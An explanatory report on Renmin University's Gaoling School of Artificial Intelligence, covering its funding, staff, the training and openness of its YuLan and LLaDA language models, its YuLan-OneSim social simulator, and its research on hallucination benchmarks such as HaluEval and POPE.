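# The Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence at Renmin University and its YuLan language models

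## What is the Gaoling School, who pays for it and what does it work on?

The Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2019 and teaches and researches AI at Renmin University of China, in Beijing. The university's main strength is the humanities and social sciences. Readers who follow AI safety are most likely to know the school from its papers. Its researchers wrote "A Survey of Large Language Models" (2023), built the YuLan language models, and study how language models come to state falsehoods or deceive. Outsiders seldom see how commercial models are made, so the school is worth knowing about because it trains its own models and also publishes on the faults of such models.

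A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is a measure of its size. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. This produces a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning trains the base model further on examples of requests and good answers. Human alignment trains it on people's preferences between answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models.

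### The gift and the rest of the money

Renmin announced the school on 19 January 2019 in a news item reprinted in 中央财经大学高等教育研究所's *高教动态* (2019), a Central University of Finance and Economics bulletin. The school formally launched in April. 浙江大学中国科教战略研究院's *高教信息动态* (2019), a Zhejiang University digest, reported then that Pan Yunhe, a former executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, would chair the academic committee.

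"Gaoling" is the Chinese name of Hillhouse, the investment firm that Renmin graduate Zhang Lei founded. His gift pays for part of the school. The fullest account of the gift is *高瓴高礼教育发展基金项目执行报告*, a report that the university's education foundation (中国人民大学教育基金会) prepared for Zhang in June 2026. It dates the pledge to 2018, whereas the January 2019 news item dated the gift to 2017. The report also gives figures for the school's other outside income.

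| Item | Million yuan | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gift: pledged | 300 | 2018 |
| Gift: received | 160 | To the end of 2025 |
| Gift: spent on the school | 15 | 2025 only |
| National and provincial research grants | Over 70 | Since the founding |
| Contracts with companies and public institutions | About 125 | Since the founding |

A little over half of the pledge had arrived after seven years, and the foundation gives no timetable for the rest. Some of the money supports the Gaoli Academy rather than the school itself. The academy, a finance and technology training unit, moved from the business school to the Gaoling School in 2019 and spent another 4.98 million yuan of the gift in 2025.

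Grants and contracts total about 195 million yuan. That averages a little under 30 million a year since 2019, nearly twice what the school drew from the gift in 2025. The comparison is rough, because a contract's full value may take years to arrive and the foundation doesn't count the university's own spending on the school. Even so, Zhang's money seems to be one source among several, and outside clients have signed contracts worth more than the state's research grants.

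### Staff, laboratories and partners

The school is small for its output, with 25 full-time teachers and 623 students: 296 undergraduates, 72 master's students and 255 doctoral students. There are about ten doctoral students per teacher. Of the teachers, 72 percent are under 40 and more than 30 percent have worked in industry.

The foundation says the school has ten research centres and laboratories. The Ministry of Education backs one for search and recommendation, and the city of Beijing backs another for large models and "smart governance". The school shares others with the telecoms operator China Unicom, the short-video firm Kuaishou, the phone maker OPPO, the education company Gaotu and the model developer Baichuan. It has also set up research units with two state bodies, the China Association for Science and Technology and the China Foreign Languages Publishing Administration, which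 publishes for readers abroad. Huawei and Baidu run training bases for its students.

Claims about the school's standing come mostly from the school and the university. The foundation's report places Renmin in the world's top ten on CSRankings for several years running, and first in web and information retrieval for four years. CSRankings is an outside ranking, but it counts papers at selected conferences, so a high rank reflects how much a university publishes there and is little evidence that the work holds up. The same report ranks the school among China's best in large models and claims that some of its core technology outperforms OpenAI's, without naming a test. Both statements are best read as the school's opinion of itself.

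### Wen Ji-Rong

Wen Ji-Rong, who leads the school, spent 14 years at Microsoft Research Asia, where he became a senior researcher and managed the Web Search and Mining Group, according to the school's staff page. He moved to Renmin in 2013 to lead its research on big data and AI, especially work that combines AI with the social sciences and humanities. Dou Zhicheng, the vice dean, and Song Ruihua, who worked on the YuLan models, are also former Microsoft Research Asia researchers. Their backgrounds help explain why the school's highest claimed ranking is in search.

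Wen also holds posts close to government. He sits on the standing committee of Beijing's political consultative conference and on the education ministry's science and technology commission. He is also chief scientist of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute.

His exact title is executive dean. Renmin University of China's *RUC and Baichuan AI Established a Large Model Joint Laboratory* (2024) calls him "Dean", but the school's own pages and Renmin University of China's *Forum on Independent AI Innovation and Development Held* (2025) use the longer title. The school's home page still listed him as executive dean in November 2025, and he signed a paper from the school in April 2026. Whether he still held the post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

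### Joining AI to the social sciences: YuLan-OneSim

The university has described the school's purpose in much the same way from the start. When the first students arrived, a university leader hoped for an "AI+X" system combining AI with Renmin's other subjects (Renmin University of China, *The 2020 Innovative Youth Talent Cultivation Forum was Held*, 2020). Renmin University of China has since opened a second AI school on its Suzhou campus for applied work, and assigns theory and the link with the humanities to the Beijing school. In November 2026 the university's president, Ma Huaide, was still calling for AI and the humanities and social sciences to strengthen each other (孙, *马怀德：推动人工智能与人文社会科学双向赋能*, 2026).

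One example is the social simulator YuLan-OneSim. Social scientists have long used agent-based models, programs that simulate many people following simple rules, to study how individual behaviour produces group outcomes. *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) replaces these rules with a language model. Each simulated person, or agent, has a profile and a memory, and the language model decides what the agent does next.

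A researcher first describes a scenario in ordinary language, such as job seekers and employers in a labour market. A language model generates questions about missing details, such as how employers choose between candidates, and writes the answers into the ODD protocol, a standard format for describing agent-based models. The system then draws a behaviour graph from this description. Each node is an action by one type of agent, and each arrow is an event that triggers another action. For instance, when a job seeker weighs up a posting and applies, that event prompts the employer to screen the application.

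The system then checks that every action lies on a path from the start of the simulation to its end, and that the graph matches the description. Next, the language model writes the code, one action at a time, and fixes the errors it finds. Finally, the system fills in the agents' profiles and relationships, and the simulation can run. The researcher can correct the result of each step.

Fifty scenarios come ready to run. They cover eight fields (economics, sociology, politics, psychology, organisation studies, demography, law and communication) and include an auction, a rebellion, a court trial and an epidemic. Across these scenarios, the generated code scored an average of 4.20 out of 5, where 4 means the code runs but needs minor manual fixes. Most of the errors were logic errors, such as a wrongly assigned value.

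To test scale, the team put about 100,000 agents on a grid and ran eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Despite its name, the simulator does not depend on the YuLan language models. Each of the three rounds took about 6,026 seconds, or 100 minutes. At that pace, 100 rounds, the length of the team's smaller experiments, would take a week. The test shows that the software can handle a population of that size, but three rounds are too few for a social pattern to form, so it does not show that larger populations give more accurate results.

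### How well do the simulations match real people?

In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (April 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues built the simulator into a larger system that also designs experiments and writes reports. They checked its results against a theory, a survey and an experiment with human participants.

The theory came from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. His 1997 model showed that when people copy neighbours who resemble them, local groups grow more alike while separate cultures survive overall. A simulation of 100 agents followed the same pattern, with average similarity rising from about 0.20 to 0.24 and the population settling into about 65 distinct cultures. This is weak evidence of realism because the set-up already made similar neighbours more likely to interact, which is the central assumption of Axelrod's model. The number of surviving cultures is also unstable.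 In the 2025 paper, a grid of the same size with the same number of cultural traits had settled at 35 to 40.

The comparison with survey data is even less convincing. The researchers simulated 221 classrooms with 5,525 pupils, whose profiles came from the China Education Panel Survey, and tested whether teachers give more attention to pupils who express themselves well, get good marks or come from well-off families. The version based on expression fitted best, but its correlation with the real pattern of attention was only 0.152, compared with 0.122 for marks and 0.113 for family. A plain regression on the survey data gave the same answer far more clearly, with expression explaining 12.1 percent of the variation in attention and the other two factors less than 1 percent each. Pupils' attention levels also changed too little in the simulation, where 1.8 percent of low-attention pupils later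 received high attention, compared with 16.6 percent in the survey.

The best result came from the experiment with people, a public goods game in which four players each have ten tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot, which is then multiplied by 1.6. Followers first saw how much a leader had put in (two, five or eight tokens) and whether the leader had chosen that amount or had no choice. The researchers ran the game with simulated followers and with 120 human participants, and the two groups' averages across the six conditions had a correlation of 0.915. Both groups gave more when the leader gave more and, less obviously, when the leader had no choice.

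The correlation rests on only six averages, and the size of the leader's contribution accounts for most of the pattern. The agents were less sensitive than people to whether the leader had acted freely, with an estimated effect of 0.104 for agents and 0.251 for people. Their answers also varied less, by a factor of 20 to 300. Wang and colleagues advise using human participants for research on intentions, differences between people or extreme behaviour. This limit would matter a great deal if anyone used such a simulator to test a policy, because the people a policy harms are often unlike the average.

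Outside use was still modest in April 2026, with a little over 100 registered users. Social scientists who reviewed the system's automatic reports gave them between 3.47 and 3.89 out of 5, and complained that the reports engaged too little with earlier research and lacked robustness checks.

### Smart governance and the governance of AI

The "smart governance" in the names of the school's laboratories means the use of AI by government, as distinct from the governance of AI, which is the rules and oversight that governments and companies apply to AI systems. Almost all of the school's practical projects are in smart governance. The foundation lists a system that combines several kinds of city data to locate problems, algorithms for allocating public rental housing and elderly care, and a platform to support small businesses. It says the housing and care tools make allocation more precise and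 fairer, but it publishes no measurements. An error in such a tool could leave a family without a home, so the lack of evidence is more serious here than in a research simulator.

In May 2025 the university and Mentougou, a district of Beijing, opened a joint centre for AI and smart governance. At the opening, Wen set out plans to strengthen AI-driven governance and expand the school's role in advising on policy, according to Renmin University of China's *AI Innovation Forum Launches New Research Hub in Beijing* (2025). This advice could cover AI regulation, but the university's account does not mention it.

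One of the undergraduate programmes at the school (中国人民大学高瓴人工智能学院) includes a course called "AI ethics and safety" (人工智能伦理与安全). It is one of five courses in an AI module from which students choose, subject to minimum requirements. It is not among the nine courses that every student on the programme takes, which cover mathematics, programming, computer systems and machine learning. The programme lists only the course's title, so it is unclear how much of it concerns the safety of advanced models rather than privacy, bias or security.

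## How were the YuLan models built, and how good and how open are they?

The school named its language models after the yulan magnolia, Renmin's campus flower. The first were chat models adapted from Meta's LLaMA models. They were released on 8 June 2023 in versions with 13 and 65 billion parameters, according to yulan-team's *YuLan-Chat*, the school's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These had received only instruction tuning. In August 2023 the team released versions with further pre-training on Chinese and English text, including one built on LLaMA-2. It then trained a 12-billion-parameter model from scratch, finished it in January 2024 and released it that July. YuLan-Mini, with 2.42 billion parameters, followed in December 2024.

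Training from scratch gave the team control over the training data and a model that was much better in Chinese. On C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, the 12-billion-parameter chat model scored 50.5, compared with 42.6 for the LLaMA-2 version. It was slightly worse in English, scoring 55.7 against 57.2 on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

In 2026 the school was using the name "YuLan3.0", which appears to mean the 12-billion-parameter model, since yulan-team's *YuLan 3* collection contains that model. In June 2026 the yulan-team account listed no YuLan series newer than YuLan-Mini.

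### Three stages of pre-training

The 12-billion-parameter YuLan model was trained on about 1.68 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 73 percent of them, and the rest included news, code, books, encyclopedias and academic papers. *YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training.

The first stage used 600 billion tokens, sampled at random from the whole collection, in passages of up to 2,048 tokens. About 76 percent of the text was English and 22 percent Chinese. The second stage used 900 billion tokens. For this stage, the team doubled the maximum passage length, raised the English share to 90 percent and added exam questions with worked answers.

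The third stage used 180 billion tokens to fill gaps in the model's knowledge of less common subjects. The team took names of people, places and events from Wikipedia and its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Encyclopedia, and had ChatGPT write questions and reference answers about them. A temporary version of YuLan, lightly tuned to answer questions, answered them, and another model, Baichuan-2-13B, checked whether each answer agreed with the reference. Where YuLan got too few questions about a subject right, the team searched its own training collection for the documents most similar to those questions and trained on them again. The team repeated this five times, until the scores stopped improving noticeably. This method selected all the Chinese text in the stage and about half of the English.

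The method depends on ChatGPT's answers being right, although ChatGPT was given the encyclopedia article to work from. The finished base model scored 59.3 on TriviaQA, a benchmark of factual questions, well below LLaMA2-13B's 75.9. Zhu and colleagues attributed the gap to data quality.

### What the exam questions did

After the first stage, the model's MMLU score was close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. The team had left exam material out of that stage because it worried that the unusual format might skew training. To test whether this omission caused the low score, the team took the model after 600 billion tokens and trained it for another 5,000 steps in three different ways.

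| Benchmark | Same data as before | Plus Chinese exams | Plus Chinese exams and MMLU-related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English exams) | 25.83 | 43.30 | 43.15 |
| Gaokao (Chinese university entrance exams) | 27.15 | 40.71 | 38.81 |
| CommonsenseQA | 13.68 | 15.64 | 18.43 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 13.78 | 13.78 | 15.75 |

Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations for the jump. Ordinary text rarely contains multiple-choice questions, so the model had little earlier training on the format. The exam material also includes explanations of why answers are right, which may help a model apply what it has learned.

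Learning the multiple-choice format probably accounts for most of the gain. At 4 million tokens a step, the extra training came to about 20 billion tokens, roughly 3 percent of what the model had already processed. The added exams were in Chinese, yet the English score rose by more than 17 points, which is too much to explain by new knowledge from so little text in another language. More likely, the model learned how to choose among four options, and its score then began to reflect knowledge it already had. A base model that scores near chance can therefore have learned much more than its score suggests, and a sudden rise can overstate what new training has added.

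The MMLU-related questions improved results on CommonsenseQA and AQuA but slightly lowered both exam scores. The team left them out of the final model to avoid benchmark contamination, which occurs when training data contains test questions or close copies of them.

### Instruction tuning and human alignment

For instruction tuning, the team gathered about 41 million examples, most of them from public collections. It also used ChatGPT to make harder examples by merging two similar requests into one, adding a follow-up question on one of 293 topics, and then rewriting that question so that answering it took more knowledge. The team scored each example's complexity with a formula based on its number of turns, its length and how badly the current model predicted the answer. It trained the model on simple examples first and progressed to complex ones.

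For human alignment, the team used about 200,000 preference pairs, each with a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The pairs came from public datasets in English and Chinese, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF and the safety dataset BeaverTails. Where a dataset recorded how many people had favoured each answer, the team dropped pairs whose counts were too close.

The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model, unlike the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each pair the team calculated:

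R = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and π₀ is that probability before the current round of training. If training has made the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, R is log 4 − log ½, or about 2.1. A high R means the model has learned to tell the two answers apart. The team kept the pairs with a low R for the next round and lowered the cut-off each time, so only the hardest pairs remained.

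Standard DPO minimises the average of −log σ(βR) over the pairs, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is a constant that sets how strongly the preferences count. This gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. The update formula printed in the YuLan report does the reverse, probably because of a sign error.

The team says on its Hugging Face page that this training improved the model's "helpfulness, honesty, and harmlessness". The technical report includes benchmarks of answer quality, which is close to helpfulness, but none for honesty or safety. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers from two models, YuLan-Chat beat four other Chinese chat models in 57 to 65 percent of comparisons. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of answer quality, it averaged 5.14, against 4.88 for the next best model.

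The closest evidence points against the claim about honesty. The TriviaQA score fell from 59.3 for the base model to 47.9 after instruction tuning and 45.6 after human alignment. Poor recall is different from dishonesty, and the scoring may have missed some of the tuned model's correct answers because of how they were worded. But a model that recalls fewer facts and still answers fluently could well mislead its users more often, so the claim needed a test.

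The report also describes YuLan as "on par with state-of-the-art" models, which was generous even at the time. Baichuan2-13B-chat, a Chinese rival of similar size, outscored YuLan-Chat on MMLU, with 57.3, and on C-Eval, with 56.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 46.3 to YuLan-Chat's 30.1.

### YuLan-Mini and the problem of unstable training

YuLan-Mini was an attempt to build a model that performs well with less training data. In *YuLan-Mini*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) used 1.08 trillion tokens from public datasets or generated with other models. They also chose a high learning rate, so each training step changed the parameters a lot. This can speed up learning, but it can also make the training error jump or the whole run fail.

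To study the problem with little compute, the team trained a model of 0.2 billion parameters and tracked its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In failing runs, the variance, or spread, of these numbers grew steadily, both over time and from layer to layer. The training error still looked normal in the early stages, so it gave no early warning.

The team found three causes. Each layer adds its output to its input, so variance accumulates with depth. The normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers between layers, produce very large updates when their inputs are too small. Attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, multiplies two sets of parameters, so growth in one set speeds up growth in the other.

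Most of the remedy is in how training starts. The team set the random starting values so that, in a network of n layers, the two parts of each layer add at most 1/(5n) and 2/(25n), respectively, to the variance. The total over all layers is therefore at most 0.28, however deep the network is. The team also used μP, an established set of scaling rules, to carry settings over from small test models to the full one.

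The error still jumped suddenly at high learning rates, so the team rewrote each block of parameters W as α × W̃, where α is a single trainable number that controls the overall size. Training can then adjust the size and pattern of the parameters separately, and in the team's tests this kept the hidden states under control. Normalising the inputs to attention, another known fix, also worked but made training 34 percent slower.

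### Twenty-seven phases and a final push

Hu and colleagues divided the training data into 27 phases of 40 billion tokens each. For most of the run, the mix was about 60 percent general English, 20 percent code, 10 percent mathematics and 10 percent Chinese. They tested the model every 4 billion tokens and could adjust the mix between phases, by no more than 3 percent at a time because larger shifts risked destabilizing the training. If the score on the coding benchmark HumanEval stalled, they might add code. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it makes HumanEval a less independent test of the result. They also removed documents that overlapped heavily with several of the benchmarks, including HumanEval.

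The last 80 billion tokens formed the annealing stage, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. Good data has the most effect at this point, so the team raised the share of instruction examples from under 5 percent to about 19 percent and added long worked solutions to hard problems. It also increased the maximum input length from 4,096 to 28,672 tokens. The final model scored 37.8 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, up from 32.6 for a version saved at 1.04 trillion tokens, but its MMLU score fell from 51.8 to 49.1.

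| Base model (2024) | Parameters | Training tokens | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | 1.08 trillion | 37.8 | 64.0 | 49.1 |
| MiniCPM | 2.6 billion | 1.06 trillion | 15.0 | 50.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 45.4 | 37.2 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 18.3 | 19.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.2 billion | 9 trillion | 7.4 | 29.3 | 63.4 |

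For its time, YuLan-Mini was very good at code and mathematics and below average in general knowledge. The comparison with MiniCPM is the most informative, because the two models are close in size and training data. The comparison with Qwen2.5 overstates YuLan-Mini's efficiency, because much of YuLan-Mini's synthetic mathematics data came from Qwen models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. YuLan-Mini therefore benefited from Alibaba's far larger training runs, but its training token total doesn't include the tokens used in them.

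These scores are now dated. Many newer open models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion at a time, not far from YuLan-Mini's total, although it needs enough memory for all 30 billion. A 2025 version scored 74.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, according to *LLaDA2.1* (2026). Some newer models of about 3 billion parameters, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM3, also have open training data. As of late 2026, YuLan-Mini is more useful as a well-documented training run than as a model to use.

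### How much computing the models took

Pre-training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token, so a common estimate of the total computing needed is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

For the 12-billion-parameter model, C is 6 × 12 billion × 1.68 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. For YuLan-Mini, it is 6 × 2.42 billion × 1.08 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10²², roughly an eighth as much.

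Zhu and colleagues used 96 Nvidia A800 chips and report a speed of about 180 trillion operations a second, which must be the speed per chip. At that speed, training would have taken 81 days. Hu and colleagues trained YuLan-Mini on 56 A800s at first and 48 later, and estimate that they reached 51.57 percent of the chips' maximum speed. Nvidia gives that maximum as 312 trillion operations a second per chip, so training would have taken 20 to 24 days.

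Both figures exclude failed runs, preliminary experiments and the generation of synthetic data, so the full projects took longer. Still, a university group could train a small model from scratch in less than a month on a few dozen chips.

### How open are the models, and who uses them?

People can download an open-weight model, and a fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe. The 12-billion-parameter model is open-weight. The team published its code and described its data sources, but the model's Hugging Face collection contains no training data. The licence terms also conflict, because the page lists the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but then limits all data and code to academic purposes.

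YuLan-Mini is much more open. The European Open Source AI Index, from a research group at Radboud University in the Netherlands, marks each part of a model as open, partial or closed. In its news post on YuLan-Mini, the European Open Source AI Index (2025) found the model fully open on nearly all its measures and ranked it second overall. By August 2026 the index's list had YuLan first, ahead of the Swiss model Apertus. The index's entry, European Open Source AI Index's *YuLan*, gives this evidence:

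| Item | Evidence for YuLan-Mini |
|---|---|
| Training data, base model | Datasets on Hugging Face, with a table of the mix in the paper |
| Training data, instruction-tuned model | The same datasets and table |
| Weights, both models | Available for download |
| Training code and its documentation | On GitHub |
| Hardware | Described in the paper |
| Papers | A preprint and a peer-reviewed version |
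| Model card (summary of the model) | On Hugging Face |
| Datasheet (description of the data) | Dataset page and list of sources |
| Licence | MIT |

The weakest item is probably the training data for the instruction-tuned model, because the evidence is the same as for the base model and the preprint mentions an instruction-tuned version only as future work. The licence may be another weak point, because the index's guidelines, in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, require an approved licence for the data and code as well as the model, but the entry mentions only the model. The index checks what a developer has published, which is easier than checking whether someone else could repeat the training.

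The school shared more than the index requires by including, on the yulan-team account, copies of YuLan-Mini saved after individual training phases. Researchers can match these copies to the data used in each phase and study when a particular ability or fault first appears.

Few people seem to have used these releases. In May 2025 all versions of YuLan-Mini together had fewer than 150 downloads a month. A year later, yulan-team's *YuLan-Mini* collection showed 12 monthly downloads for the base model and about 1,870 for the instruction-tuned version. One of the training datasets had nearly as many, about 1,780. The 12-billion-parameter base model had 12 downloads a month in mid-2026. These counts are only a rough measure of use, since automated programs also download models and some users get them elsewhere.

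### LLaDA: filling in the blanks

The school's most widely used language model is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model released in 2025 that the school now calls YuLan-LLaDA. It is a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, whereas the YuLan models described above generate text from left to right, one token at a time.

The training resembles a fill-in-the-gaps exercise. For each passage, the program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model predicts all the hidden tokens, using the text on both sides of each gap. The program divides the training error by t so that passages with few gaps still count. Because t varies, the model is trained on everything from restoring one missing word to writing a passage from nothing.

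To answer a question, LLaDA starts with the question followed by a row of blanks. It predicts every blank at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, turns the rest back into blanks and repeats until none remain. It might fill in the end of a sentence before the middle.

The main result was that a model of this kind could follow instructions and learn from examples in a prompt, abilities that many researchers had linked to generating text from left to right. The team's project page, GSAI-ML's *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describes LLaDA as "rivaling LLaMA3 8B", but it was still behind the best models of its size. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaDA's base model at 65.9 on MMLU and 35.4 on HumanEval, compared with 71.9 and 56.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so the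 gap may be due as much to data as to method.

Their own model, iLLaDA, provides a test of that possibility. The school built it with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and trained it on 12 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND formula, 35 times as many as YuLan-Mini. The base model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, just ahead of Qwen2.5 7B at 63.3. Part of that lead comes from a new way of scoring multiple-choice answers. The team reports results from both the old and new methods on two benchmarks, and using the old one for those two reduces the lead from 0.6 points to about 0.3.

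After instruction tuning, iLLaDA averaged 67.1, well behind Qwen2.5's 77.1. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because Qwen2.5 also had reinforcement learning and iLLaDA did not, but they have not tested this explanation. iLLaDA's base model matched Qwen2.5's, but Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so iLLaDA was still behind newer systems.

Other successors were built for speed and scale. Left-to-right models normally produce one token per pass through the network. *LLaDA2.1* can revise tokens it has filled in, so it can fill in less certain tokens on each pass. Its fast mode averaged 5.93 tokens per pass and scored 72.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 73.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A slower mode averaged 3.64 tokens per pass and scored 73.5. Each pass may take more computation in a diffusion model, so these figures don't directly measure time saved. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) has 30 billion parameters,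 of which it uses 3 billion at a time, and was trained on 23.5 trillion tokens, about 65 percent of Qwen3's total.

LLaDA has far more users than the other YuLan models. In May 2026, GSAI-ML's *LLaDA-8B-Base* page showed 85,924 monthly downloads, about 46 times the figure for the instruction-tuned YuLan-Mini. Citations and outside support also suggest real use. At least 21 models on Hugging Face cite the LLaDA paper, and NVIDIA's *LLaDA* documentation includes ready-made training recipes for it. YuLan-Mini is better documented, but it was one of many small left-to-right models, whereas LLaDA gave researchers a kind of model they could not easily get elsewhere.

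## What has the school found about whether language models can be trusted?

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false or that its source doesn't support. The school's researchers have measured how often this happens and what makes it more likely. They have also studied inflated test scores, the use of weaker models to train stronger ones, and search engines that favour machine-written text. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the error rates are out of date, though the test designs and some of the causes identified are less dated.

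### Can a model spot a false answer?

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recognise hallucinations in text, using false answers written by ChatGPT. For each of 30,000 examples of question answering, conversation and news summaries, ChatGPT received the right answer, wrote two false ones and chose the more plausible. One question was which US highway leads to Zilpo Road and is also known as the Midland Trail. The right answer is Highway 60, and the false one was Highway 70.

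Each model then received either the true or the false answer and had to classify it as containing a hallucination or not. Guessing would score about 50 percent. ChatGPT scored 62.6 percent on questions, 72.4 on conversations and 58.5 on summaries. In about 80 percent of the summaries it got wrong, the false version contained information that was true but didn't match the article. Relevant text from Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's score on questions to 76.8, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 59.6.

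The test was probably harder for ChatGPT than for other models, because ChatGPT had picked the falsehoods it rated most plausible. When given the true and false answers to a question side by side, it chose correctly only 49.2 percent of the time.

The team also collected 5,000 real ChatGPT answers to everyday requests. Three people checked each answer, and in 977 cases, or 19.5 percent, at least two of them found hallucinations. The team had kept only the requests to which ChatGPT gave the least consistent answers, so this isn't its normal error rate.

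Models' scores on these 5,000 answers also need careful interpretation. ChatGPT scored 79.4 percent, but a program that always answered "no hallucination" would have scored 80.5. Another table in the paper lists ChatGPT's score as 86.2. Vicuna, an open model, scored 19.5, the same score as a program that always answered "hallucination". HaluEval has nevertheless become a common test, and *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes it.

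### What makes false statements more likely?

The follow-up, *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), measured how often models themselves hallucinate. The team compiled 8,770 questions in five fields. They used GPT-4 to split each answer into factual statements and judge whether each was true. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one false statement.

| Model | Biomedicine | Finance | Science | Education | General knowledge |
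|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 25.3 | 18.3 | 33.1 | 47.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50.6 | 46.2 | 34.4 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| YuLan-Chat 13B | 60.9 | 46.2 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 68.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 52.6 | 53.5 | 39.1 | 62.1 | 79.2 |

The YuLan model tested here is an early version adapted from LLaMA, not the one the school trained from scratch. This version did about as well as other open models of its size and much worse than ChatGPT. Its result in biomedicine was the worst of the 11 models.

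The researchers then looked for causes at each stage of a model's training and use, with these results:

- **Amount of pre-training.** They tested 11 saved copies of Baichuan 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training. Its benchmark scores rose as training went on, but its hallucination rate went up and down.
- **Familiarity of the subject.** ChatGPT and Llama 2 made the fewest errors about the people, places and things that Wikipedia mentions most often.
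- **Instruction tuning.** Removing the easiest and hardest examples from a larger training set helped. In biomedicine, the share of answers with an error was 57.4 percent after this change, compared with 71.1 percent for the original set.
- **Human feedback.** Training the open model Alpaca on corrected answers reduced its rate from 65.3 to 55.3 percent in general knowledge, but only from 48.0 to 47.0 in science.
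- **Compression.** Storing a model's parameters at lower precision saves memory but tended to increase errors. With 4-bit storage, Llama 2-Chat 13B's rate in biomedicine rose from 70.6 to 78.0 percent.

Li and colleagues also conclude that pre-training a model on text from a particular field, such as scientific papers, greatly reduces its errors in that field. Their evidence for this is weak. Galactica, trained on scientific text, did better on science questions than GPT-NeoX, but Falcon, trained mostly on web pages, did better than both. The three models also differ in size and in how their developers cleaned the data.

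The most effective remedy was retrieval, or searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. With two snippets from Bing, ChatGPT's error rate in biomedicine fell from 48.8 to 24.0 percent. In finance, retrieval reduced the number of ChatGPT's answers that contained an error, but the average share of false statements in an answer rose from 13.6 to 15.3 percent. This can happen if the answers become shorter, because an answer with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong.

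Asking a model to check and correct its own answer helped only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters. The smaller ones sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones.

All these rates depend heavily on which questions were chosen. The team kept questions that ChatGPT answered inconsistently, and used the same measure to pick a smaller set of 1,000 for the experiments on causes and remedies. In biomedicine, ChatGPT's rate was 14.7 percent on the full set and 48.8 percent on the smaller one. Li and colleagues warn that their figures may be well above the rate in normal use, and *HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark, makes the same criticism.

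GPT-4's judgement is another possible source of error. GPT-4 agreed with human checkers on 91.5 to 94.7 percent of ChatGPT's answers, depending on the field. But most of ChatGPT's statements were true, so a judge that marked every statement true would also have agreed with the checkers most of the time.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe images can hallucinate too, by mentioning objects that aren't there. An earlier method counted such objects in the captions a model wrote, but the result depended on the wording of the request. When LLaVA, an open image model, was asked for "a short caption", 10.5 percent of the objects it mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 18.8 percent when it was asked for "a brief description".

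In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) replaced captions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", in a test they called POPE. They used 500 images with six questions each, and the right answer to half the questions was "yes". For the other half, they asked about objects that weren't in the image, chosen at random, from the most common objects in the image collection, or from objects that usually appear alongside something in the picture. The last kind was the hardest, such as a question about a missing chair in a picture of a dining table.

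InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7 percent of questions correctly with random objects and 74.4 percent with the hardest ones. LLaVA scored 54.4 and 50.8 percent because it answered "yes" at least 95 percent of the time. The researchers traced much of the problem to training data. About half of the absent objects that models mentioned in captions were among the ten most common in the image collection that developers had used to build much of the training data.

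POPE's main measure, the F1 score, hides the bias towards "yes". It combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds, so a model can get a respectable 66.7 by always answering "yes", whatever the picture shows. POPE also tests only whether an object is present, so a model can do well and still get an object's colour, number or position wrong.

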